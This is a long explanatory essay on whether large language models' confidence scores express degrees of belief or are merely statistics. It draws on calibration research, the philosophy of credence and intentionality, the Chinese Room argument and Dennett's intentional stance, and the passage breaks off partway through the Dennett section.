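# Do AI confidence scores express beliefs or only statistics?

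## What confidence scores are and what it would take for them to express belief

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. Users can usually get a measure of how sure the model is of an answer by asking it for a percentage, by asking the question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back, or by reading the probabilities that the network computes. Any number or phrase that they get in this way is a confidence score. Engineers use the scores to decide how much to trust an answer. Researchers who evaluate models often go further and describe a model as, say, 75% confident that something is true.

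A person who is 75% confident has a degree of belief, and "I'm about 75% sure" puts it into words. It is an open question whether a language model has degrees of belief and, if it does, whether its confidence scores have anything to do with them. A score might be only a statistical output that happens to match how often the model is right. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mostly mean it literally. They also think the evidence doesn't settle whether those attributions are ever true.

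### From text to probabilities

The network works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It converts each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a token's numbers in the light of the tokens before it. At the end it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a last step, called softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

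$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 0, then at temperature 1 "Yes" gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, which is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. At temperature 2 the logits are divided by 2, giving 1 and 0, and "Yes" gets 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. At temperature 0.5 it gets 0.98, though the network's computation is the same in all three cases.

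To write text, the program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it might pick "David" and then "Fincher".

Developers set the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, by training. They run the network on enormous amounts of text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights to give that token more probability. This pretraining produces a network that is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. According to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers usually then train it on sample conversations, and after that on responses that people have ranked, which favours outputs that are helpful, honest and harmless. So the percentage a chatbot gives is shaped both by a great deal of human writing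 in which people say how sure they are and by later training that favoured some ways of answering over others.

### Three scores for one question

Keeling and Street sort the ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups, and the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" can illustrate all three.

A researcher can ask a model how confident it is that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "Yes". If it outputs "75%", that is its reported confidence. The researcher can instead ask the question itself 100 times, each in a new conversation. If the model answers "Yes" 95 times, the sampling agreement is 95%. This method also works for open questions. If the model answers "Who directed Fight Club?" with David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the agreement on Fincher is 40%. The researcher can also read off the token probability of "Yes" without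 sampling any answers. This is the probability that softmax assigns to "Yes" as the next token after the question.

These scores are related. When the answer is a single token and the program samples from the full distribution, the share of "Yes" answers over many trials converges on the token probability of "Yes", so sampling agreement is a slow way of estimating that probability. The relationship is less direct for longer answers, because many different strings of tokens can give the same answer. Reported confidence differs from both because the "75" in "75%" is itself sampled text, with its own token probability. A network could give 0.3 to "75", 0.3 to "90" and the rest to other figures, so the figure the user sees would depend partly on chance.

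The user's sampling settings also affect confidence scores. With the toy logits above, 100 trials would produce about 88 answers of "Yes" at temperature 1 and about 73 at temperature 2. Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, just enough of them to reach a total probability of p. When p is close to 0, the model will give nearly the same answer every time, however evenly the network spread its probabilities. Keeling and Street observe that if a model has degrees of belief, they presumably lie in its weights, which these settings don't change. They suggest that temperature 1 with no restriction on sampling is the least arbitrary choice, because it reproduces the distribution that the network learned in training. This removes the distortion but, as they point out, gives no reason to think that the undistorted number measures a degree of belief.

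Engineers mostly judge confidence scores by two other standards, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match success rates, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a generalisation of AUROC called the concordance index, which measures how often a set of predictions puts cases in the right order.

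A model can fully meet one of the two standards and fail the other. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a score of 70% has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. One that gives all its right answers 20% and all its wrong ones 10% has an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. Both standards concern only the scores and the answers, so a table of past success rates, sorted by type of question, could do well on calibration even though nobody would say the table has beliefs.

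### What a credence is

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. It is how confident someone is in a proposition, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is a convention. In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz is attracted to an account in which the numbers measure comparative confidence (being surer of one thing than of another), which shows up in bets and other choices.

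Mentalists and behaviourists have long disagreed about what sort of thing a credence is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, illustrate the disagreement with a trip to a coffee shop. Franz leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. Mentalists hold that this desire and belief are states of Franz that help cause his walk, and that they are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Behaviourists hold that talk of his beliefs and desires only redescribes a pattern in what he does. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically take the mentalist side and economists the behaviourist one.

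Behaviourists can put a number on a credence without looking inside anyone's head. Suppose a woman does not care whether she holds a ticket that pays £10 if Fincher directed Fight Club or one that pays £10 with a known chance of 75%. Her choices then give her a credence of 0.75 that he directed it. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to do this without any known chances to compare with. He treated an act as something that leads to an outcome in each possible state of the world, and asked what follows if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires a choice between two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. If the preferences obey all the axioms, there is exactly one credence function $cr$, together with a utility function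 $u$ (unique except for its zero point and its unit), such that the person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ just when

$$\sum_s cr(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s cr(s)\,u(g(s))$$

On the behaviourist reading, having the credence is nothing more than making choices that fit the formula. Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices might be good evidence of a mental state without being the state itself.

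Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to language models must have the mentalist reading in mind. These researchers hope to learn something about how a model processes a question, which a summary of its choices could not tell them. They also offer reported percentages and counts of answers as evidence, rather than the consistent choices a behaviourist would ask for. This seems a fair description of the field in 2024. It fits less well now, since Smolin and Wilder collect decisions and bets from models alongside stated probabilities and test whether a single number predicts all of them. A behaviourist could accept a good enough fit as settling the matter, but a mentalist would want to know what inside the network produces it.

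A credence in a claim is also different from an estimate that one's own answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked who directed a famous film and answers "Fincher" with 90% confidence. The 90% could reflect a degree of belief that Fincher directed it, or it could reflect the fact that the model gets most questions about famous films right. A teacher who knows a pupil's record can give the pupil's answer a 90% chance of being correct without having her own view about who directed the film, and a system might treat its own answers the same way. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper, cites findings on both abilities. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. Work by Freedman and Toni from 2025 suggests that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability, which require, for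 instance, that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. These results are compatible, because a system could predict its own success rate well without having coherent opinions about directors.

Philosophers disagree about whether the "75%" in a 75% credence describes the attitude or its content. On the traditional view, it describes the attitude. A person who is nearly sure of rain and one who doubts it have attitudes of different strength to the same content, that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that the degree is part of what the person believes. On their view, to be fairly confident of rain is to believe that rain is probable, and belief itself does not come in degrees. They mean evidential probability, which is how well the evidence supports a claim. In their example, the toss of a fair coin decides whether the next toss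 will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. After the first toss, the objective chance of heads on the second is 0 or 1, but for someone who has not seen the result, the evidential probability is ½. Moon and Jackson defend a related view in *Credence*.

Schwarz thinks this gets credence wrong. Someone could accept bets on a claim and say she is confident of it, yet judge that the evidence gives it a low probability. She may be irrational, but we can make sense of her, which we couldn't do if her confidence were simply a belief about evidential probability. He adds that decision theory explains choices by credences and utilities alone. If credences are beliefs about probability, then, oddly, all a person's other beliefs play no part in explaining what she does.

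The dispute affects what to look for in a language model. If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right, a system with credences must be able to represent probabilities, and "75%" would directly state the content of its belief. On the traditional view, the system needs only a state that is about Fincher and can be stronger or weaker. It could have such a state without any grasp of probability. Expressing the state's strength as a number would be a separate skill, which the system might lack.

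### What it takes to express a belief

Beliefs are about things, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, as a person's thought about Fincher is usually supposed to be. Intentionality is derived if it comes from the people who make, use or interpret the thing that has it, as with the ink marks on a cinema ticket. Even people who deny that language models think can grant them derived intentionality. Millière and Buckner cite Emma Borg, who holds that the models' outputs inherit meaning from the human language community, although the models lack original intentionality.

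A score can therefore have a meaning without expressing a belief. It expresses a belief only if the system has that belief and the score depends on it. A man who reads "I am 75% sure" from a card someone has handed him does not express his credence, even if he happens to be 75% sure, because he would have read it out whatever he thought. The dependence need not be perfect, as long as the reports as a whole would shift if the credence did. Keeling and Street object that a model's output is randomly sampled, so no single report can directly reveal any credence it has. But they allow that people are much the same, since a credence of 0.95 might lead someone to say 93% on one day and 96% on another.

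Calibration is not a test of whether a confidence score expresses belief. An overconfident person who says "99%" and is right half the time may be expressing her credence perfectly, even though the credence is wrong. Conversely, Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues (2022) that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

With both conditions in place, there are four possible answers to the question whether a given score expresses a belief.

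- The system has no epistemic attitude, that is, no state that takes a stand on whether anything is true. The score is then like a barometer reading, which can be very useful and is nobody's opinion. John Searle's argument that handling symbols by rule is not understanding them points this way. Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts it well points the other way.

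- The system has attitudes, but only about text. Keeling and Street note that if researchers attributed to models only confidence that one token follows others, the attribution could be shorthand for a token probability. Such confidence is easy to mistake for an opinion about the world. After "The flat-earther was asked whether the Earth is round. He answered", a good predictor gives "No" a high probability, and it would be a mistake to read this as doubt about the shape of the Earth.

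- The system has a credence about the world, and the score fails to express it. Keeling and Street take this possibility seriously: models might have credences while the usual methods of measuring them miss. The obstacle could be the sampling, the user's settings, training that favoured a certain tone, or the lack of any sound rule for turning token probabilities into credences (a bridge principle, in their terms).

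- The system has a credence about the world, and the score depends on it in the right way. The score is then an expression of belief in the same sense as a person's "I'm about 75% sure", though it may be a noisy one and the belief may be mistaken.

The answer may differ between scores and between systems. A model's reported confidence might depend on an internal state about Fincher, while the token probability of "Yes" might mostly reflect how people tend to answer questions of that form. Further training could also change what a reported percentage depends on, in which case a chatbot and the pretrained model it was made from would need separate answers.

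## The case that the scores are only statistics

People who think a model's confidence scores are only statistics can accept that the scores are often well calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time. They deny that beliefs are needed to explain this. If a model's scores can be calibrated without the model having any degree of belief in its answers, then calibration is not evidence that it has one.

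### Calibration is cheap

If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if he uses no information about that day's weather. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. Someone who always says 50% is calibrated there, and so is someone with a crystal ball who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Dawid treats calibration as a sanity check that can show a forecaster is doing something wrong but can't show that he has any skill.

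Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart use the same weather in *Calibeating* (2022), with rain on odd days and none on even days. To calculate the calibration error, they group days by forecast and square the gap between each forecast and the share of its days that were wet. A forecaster who always says 50% has no gap after an even number of days. After an odd number $t$, it has rained on $(t+1)/2$ of them, so the forecast is off by $1/(2t)$ and the error is $1/(4t^2)$. By day 101 the error is about 0.00002, almost the same as the zero error of a forecaster who predicts every day correctly.

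What he lacks is sharpness, since his forecasts carry no information about one day rather than another. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does pick this up. As *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains, it splits into a part for calibration and a part for sharpness:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-a_i)^2=\sum_p \frac{n_p}{N}(p-\bar a_p)^2+\sum_p \frac{n_p}{N}\,\bar a_p(1-\bar a_p)$$

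Here $p_i$ is the forecast for day $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Of the $N$ days, $n_p$ had the forecast $p$, and $\bar a_p$ is the share of those days when it rained. Lower scores are better. The man who always says 30% gets 0 on the first part and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the second, while the crystal ball gets 0 on both.

A constant forecaster has to know the local climate, but Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), also by Foster and Hart, describes a way of choosing forecasts that guarantees calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to pick his number partly by chance, for instance 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Any fixed rule would fail in a place where it rained exactly on the days when the rule put the chance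 of rain below 50%. Economists who design tests for experts have had to take this into account. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces pass-or-fail tests with contracts whose payments depend on what happens, and examines which ones a forecaster will accept.

An engineer can also calibrate a model without changing its weights. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it, the engineer divides a trained network's logits by a single constant, which she tunes on examples with known answers. With the toy logits of 2 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the score for "Yes" from 88% to 73%, which is the right correction if such answers are right 73% of the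 time. Because the weights stay the same, the correction can't have given the model a credence it lacked.

Scores that need correcting from outside can still express beliefs. An editor who has learned that a reporter's "90% sure" is worth about 75% can rescale everything he tells her, and he still has beliefs. A better reply is that discrimination, which means scoring right answers above wrong ones, is not easy to add by rescaling. Someone who always says 30% has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and rescaling won't improve it. For questions with two possible answers, rescaling leaves the scores in the same order. So if a model's scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, something in the model varies with whether it is right, and no engineer added it afterwards.

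If a model's scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the model isn't giving every answer the same score, but the scores may still be only statistics. A barometer has no beliefs, yet it gives different readings before wet and dry days. A model's scores could differ in this way because some kinds of question are harder than others, and human writing contains many clues about which kinds those are.

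### Copying how people talk

People write "definitely Paris" about the capital of France and "no idea, maybe 1740?" about the date of a minor battle. A network that learns to continue such text will put high numbers after easy questions and low ones after hard questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, raised and tested the worry that a calibrated model might be doing only this.

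Philosophers would call imitation a debunking explanation of the model's reports, meaning one that explains why someone says a thing equally well whether or not the thing is true. If a boy says he saw a ghost because his brother dared him to, his saying so is no evidence of a ghost. Likewise, if a model outputs "90%" because people tend to write "90%" after similar questions, the output is no evidence that the model has a credence of 0.9.

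The sceptic needs more than the fact that models learned to talk about confidence from people. A child also learns "probably" and "I'm certain" from adults, and then uses the words for her own states of mind. The question is whether a model's reports depend on how sure people usually are about such questions, which would be imitation, or on how likely this particular model is to be right, which would be self-assessment. These differ wherever models and people are good at different things. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 that they studied, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at sums like 2 × 3 × 7. A model that only imitated people would be confident about such sums despite being bad at them.

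Lin and colleagues created 21 kinds of arithmetic task and measured how often GPT-3 got each kind right at each level of difficulty. They then trained it further on about 10,000 questions involving addition or subtraction. Each question was paired with GPT-3's own answer and, as the confidence to report, its success rate on questions of that kind. They then asked for its confidence on two new sets of questions, one of harder problems, mostly multiplication and division, and one of easier questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

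The model's reports stayed moderately calibrated on both question sets, but on multiplication they did slightly worse than a fixed score fitted to the training questions, with a Brier score of 0.155 against 0.153. The fixed score was also much better calibrated there, with an average error of 8.5 percentage points against 19.0. On the questions with many answers, the model did better, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341. Part of that gap arose because the fixed score was 31.1 percentage points too low for these easier questions. By the formula above, this added 0.311², or 0.097, to its Brier score. The best possible constant would therefore have scored 0.244, still worse than the model, so the model's reports must have carried some information about which answers were right.

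The information in the reports did not come only from the token probability of the answer. The reports had a lower error than that probability on the questions with many answers (0.220 against 0.374) but a higher error on the multiplication set (0.155 against 0.104). Lin and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical formula that predicted difficulty from the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. The formula did worse than the model on both sets. On the questions with many answers, its error was 0.297 against the model's 0.290. That gap is weak evidence because it is only 0.007, and the model's error in this comparison is well above the 0.220 in the main results. The gap on the multiplication set, 0.177 against 0.127, is more convincing.

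The best evidence against imitation is in an appendix to Lin and colleagues' paper. They tested a version in which the model gave its confidence in words, first using "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They then tried the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", each standing for a range of probabilities, and the names worked very slightly better. Nobody writes "sam" to mean that they are rather unsure, so the model can't have learned that usage by copying how people talk about confidence.

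Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They trained it to report its success rate on a whole kind of question. As they admit, "10 × 10 = 100" might therefore get a low figure because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit multiplication. This training rewards GPT-3 for sorting questions by how well it does on them, without specifically rewarding it for reporting how sure it is of each answer.

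The same test would be harder to interpret with a newer model. Training text now includes much writing about what language models get wrong, so a model that only imitates that text might still report low confidence on the questions it is likely to miss. A better test would keep the questions fixed and change the model. Researchers could train one of two identical copies on a set of facts about obscure film directors, then ask both copies the same questions about those facts. The trained copy should be more confident if the scores reflect a model's own chances of being right, but the two should be equally confident if the scores only reflect how people talk about such questions.

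Another test would train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes from its questions, answers and past results. If the second model predicts them as well as the first model's own reports do, there is no reason to think that the reports draw on information that only the first model has. If a model passed both tests, imitation would no longer explain its reports, but researchers would have to trace how the network computes them to learn what does.

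### The Chinese Room

John Searle published his best-known argument against computer understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes them back. His answers look like a fluent speaker's to the people outside. He understands none of it, yet he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

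Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room is asked, in Chinese, whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and how sure he is. Following the rulebook, he passes out a slip that reads, in Chinese, "Yes, 70%". He may be certain that Fincher directed it, or he may never have heard of the film. The slip would read the same either way, so the 70% doesn't express his confidence. On Searle's view, it doesn't express the rulebook's confidence either. The marks on the slip have only derived intentionality, which means that their meaning comes from people who read Chinese.

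Most critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. That is true of the man, but it doesn't quite follow that nothing going on inside him understands Chinese. Daniel Dennett objects to the argument's starting point, because he denies that even people have original intentionality.

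Nobody wrote the rules that language models follow, and this difference from the room might matter. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that the models compute with long lists of numbers shaped by training, rather than with symbols and explicit instructions. But he thinks the old worry returns in a new form, since a list of numbers needs a connection to the world as much as a symbol does. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, illustrates the difficulty with a table that pairs Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. However long the table gets, it contains nothing about how the symbols relate to things in the world, and the same seems true of a network's record of which words appear together.

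### The argument from missing intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from two premises, without a thought experiment about a room.

1. Words that someone or something produces on a given occasion have a literal meaning only if the producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.

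It follows that a model's outputs mean nothing, however sensible they look.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they take her to be talking about that. Even so, most people would judge that what she said is false. Her intention fixed what "bat" meant, although another reading was more natural for her listeners. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for every word, because marks on paper have no meaning of their own and could mean different things in countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. So, they argue, a speaker's attitudes have to settle which set of conventions she is following.

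They don't require Sita to form a plan before she speaks. An intention can be implicit. If a thought about a flying mammal explains why she said "bat", then she intended to talk about a flying mammal.

If the argument is sound, a "70%" that a model outputs is not a claim about anything. Nobody meant it as a credence that Fincher directed the film or as an estimate that the answer "Fincher" was correct, so there would be no fact about which it was. This seems harsh when the user has just asked, "How likely is it, in per cent, that your answer is correct?" When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", whose meaning depends on whom a person is compared with, they set aside outputs that get their meaning from the user's prompt. Confidence reports nearly always follow such a prompt, but it can only settle what "70%" is a probability of, and only if the numeral already has a meaning.

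#### Can words inherit what they refer to?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can get its reference from its history. They imagine ants crawling through sand and leaving a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They compare this with a logic student called Luke, who has never heard of Peano before, reads the same sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. Luke makes a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, whereas the ants' trail has no meaning. Luke has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about him is wrong. He can still refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

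Language models also learn their words from text with such a history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of contact with the world doesn't necessarily prevent a model's words from referring. They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language through a screen. Most people would say that Izzy's messages about Peano are about Peano. This counts against the idea that reference requires eyes and hands. But Izzy has a mind, so his case leaves open whether something without one could refer.

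Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that history matters to reference but deny that it is enough. They quote Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the historical view, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has a historical link to Napoleon but isn't referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They suggest that the intention could be slight, like one a small child has but can't describe, and they leave open whether models can have it. They don't claim to have a decisive argument that models' words refer. Much therefore depends on the second premise.

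#### Do models lack the intentions?

Some of the reasons that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for the second premise are weak. They point out that tokens are often fragments of words, so splitting text into tokens loses track of which units have a meaning. But people can read even though letters aren't units of meaning either. They also say that a network encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whether it stands for an animal or a piece of equipment. This is true only when the word first enters the network. Grindrod describes how older systems gave "bank" one fixed list for both rivers and finance, and how the networks behind today's chatbots were designed to avoid this. Each layer replaces a word's list with a blend of the lists around it, so the list for "bank" next to "river" soon differs from the list for "bank" next to "loan". The network therefore has enough information to keep the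 two senses apart, even if that falls short of knowing what a river is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make two further arguments about training. The first is that nothing in a network could encode that its data are language, since engineers have trained networks of the same design on images, brain scans and proteins. But these networks share only a design, and training on English produces very different weights from training on proteins. The second argument is that because developers train models to predict tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about tokens. Grindrod replies to arguments of this kind that statistical analysis often works by finding hidden factors behind the patterns in its data, and that word meanings could be among those factors. In one well-known result, a network represented words as points in a space, and the step from "man" to "woman" had nearly the same length and direction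 as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had programmed anything about gender into the network.

Their most interesting observation is that a model that samples its tokens can name Fincher as the film's director in one conversation and Sofia Coppola in the next, whereas Sita expresses the same belief however she words it. This is certainly evidence against the model having a settled belief that Fincher directed the film. But a person who had no idea and had to guess might also give different names on different days, and an unsure person like this is likely to have middling credences.

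None of this shows that models have these attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what would make any state in the network about bats, rather than about which words tend to appear near "bat". Finding out requires looking inside the network, because a description of the training task doesn't settle the question.

### Meaning without belief

Grindrod resists the conclusion differently, by denying that words need intentions behind them to be about things. Philosophers have one set of theories about how thoughts come to be about things and another about how words do. He thinks most discussion of language models has wrongly used the theories about thoughts. Words come to be about things more easily, because a speaker can rely on a language that already exists. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, he argues that even if people needed intentions to set up a convention, it doesn't follow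 that everyone who uses it later needs them each time.

Grindrod tries this out on two theories. Gareth Evans held that every name comes with a body of information that circulates in a community. Producers of the information have dealings with the thing named and can add to what is known about it, while consumers only use what is already there. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On this view, models are consumers of every name they use, so their words would refer, but the models would depend wholly on people for this. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, and Grindrod has to drop that requirement to get this result.

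Ruth Millikan's account needs less alteration. She thinks of words as devices that people keep reproducing because they do something useful for speaker and hearer. A particular use of a word has its meaning because the word's job helps to explain why it turned up there, whatever was in the speaker's mind. The job of a word plays no part in explaining an ant's trail. Nor does it explain much about a crude program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. A large model, Grindrod suggests, has absorbed so much about when people use a word, and for what, that the word's job does help to explain its output. "70%" would then mean 70% because people have long used such figures to tell each other how far to rely on something. (Whether a history of selection could also give content to a model's own internal states is a separate question.)

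Grindrod admits that words such as "that" remain a problem for this argument, because what they refer to often depends on a gesture, a tone of voice or something in view, and a model has little or no access to these. Percentages are among the easier cases, because they mean much the same in every context and the user's question usually makes clear what they measure.

In his reply, Grindrod also concedes nearly all of the sceptic's case about belief. He agrees that a model trained only to predict the next word does not plausibly have mental states about the world. He imagines a network trained on an elaborate invented language in which no expression stands for anything, and which the network would presumably still learn to predict very well. But he claims that a model's outputs can have meaning even without such states. If he is right, "70%" may mean 70% even though no one holds a credence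 of 0.7.

A probability can have a definite meaning without anyone believing it. A weather app can show a 70% chance of rain for a village that no forecaster has ever thought about, because a program worked out the figure overnight. Anyone can check the figure against the rain, but until someone in the village looks at the app, nobody is 70% confident that it will rain there. The names in the arithmetic experiment are an even clearer example, because three researchers decided that "Sam" would stand for a range of probabilities.

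In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalise this division of labour. A person with a question can interpret what others have written, and she can also look at the world herself. When she asks a model, her prompt goes in as tokens and more tokens come out, which she interprets as claims about the world, but no step in this process corresponds to looking. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models bypass the problem of connecting symbols to things without solving it, because they work with material that people have already connected to things.

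The dispute over meaning therefore settles less about belief than it first appears to. Outputs may have meaning without any attitude behind them, and a lack of meaning would not rule out an attitude, since a dog can expect its dinner without having any words. The second premise, that models lack even implicit beliefs about the things words stand for, would rule it out, but the arguments for that premise are the least secure part of the case.

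"I'm about 70% sure" sounds like an opinion because, until recently, fluent and responsive language came only from people, so readers hear a mind behind it even when they know that a program produced it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this linguistic pareidolia and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. They add that such impressions aren't always false, but the effect makes them weak evidence of a mind.

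### Relying on a score that nobody believes

Sceptics about AI belief can still accept that people learn from the scores. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider chatbot outputs meaningless, but they expect people to keep learning from them. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, she will take "bat" to stand for the animal, because that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to teach her something. She reads the words as if a competent speaker had produced them, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. They don't count what she learns as testimony, because they think nobody has told her anything.

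Falling air pressure often comes before rain, and people have long checked barometer readings against the weather. They can trust a confidence score in roughly the same way if it has been reliable and the conditions in which it was reliable still hold. The second requirement is easy to overlook. A barometer carried up a mountain reads low even in perfect weather. In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-3's confidence scores were much better calibrated on the kinds of question that Lin and colleagues had trained it on than on new ones, and they were too low when the questions got easier. An engineer who has calibrated a chatbot on film trivia can't assume that answers it scores at 70% will be right 70% of the time when people ask about their medication. She needs to check a new set of answers on that subject.

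## The case from the intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career arguing against the sceptics' assumption that a system could behave just as a believer would and still lack beliefs. He held that if we can reliably predict what a system does by treating it as a believer, then it is a believer. This is the most direct argument for reading a model's confidence score as a belief. But on Dennett's view belief depends on what a system does, so the argument lends little support to a score that has no bearing on anything else the system does.

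### Three ways to predict a machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways that someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. The physical stance is to calculate what the electricity in its circuits will do, which would take her far too long. The design stance is to work through the program's instructions, trusting the machine to work as designed. People also take this stance when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope was the intentional stance, which is to ask what a good player would do if it wanted to win and knew where the pieces were.

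In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in more detail. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. As a rule, she should credit it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true ones. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate as the system makes mistakes.

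The procedure works well on chatbots. If a user pastes in an email that moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and asks for a note to the team, anyone can predict that the note will say Thursday. They can do this by treating the model as knowing what the email says and wanting to help, whereas hardly anyone could do it from the network's weights.

In 1971 Dennett was cautious about what such successes prove. He wrote that in defining these systems he was not saying that they really have beliefs. People could call what they attributed to the computer "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and would make the same predictions. By 1981 he was bolder, claiming that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

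### Patterns that are really there

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, had objected that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would have no use for the intentional stance. They would no more think of people as having beliefs than engineers think of thermostats that way, so whether someone has beliefs would seem to depend on the observer.

Dennett answered with a thought experiment about a phone call. Mrs Gardner says on the phone that her husband is coming home early with his boss and should buy some wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian could also predict this, but only by calculating a huge number of physical events, including the car's braking for another car miles away, and could not explain how the human did it without those calculations. Dennett concluded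 that the Martian is missing something objective, since countless other sequences of physical events would also have brought the wine to the house.

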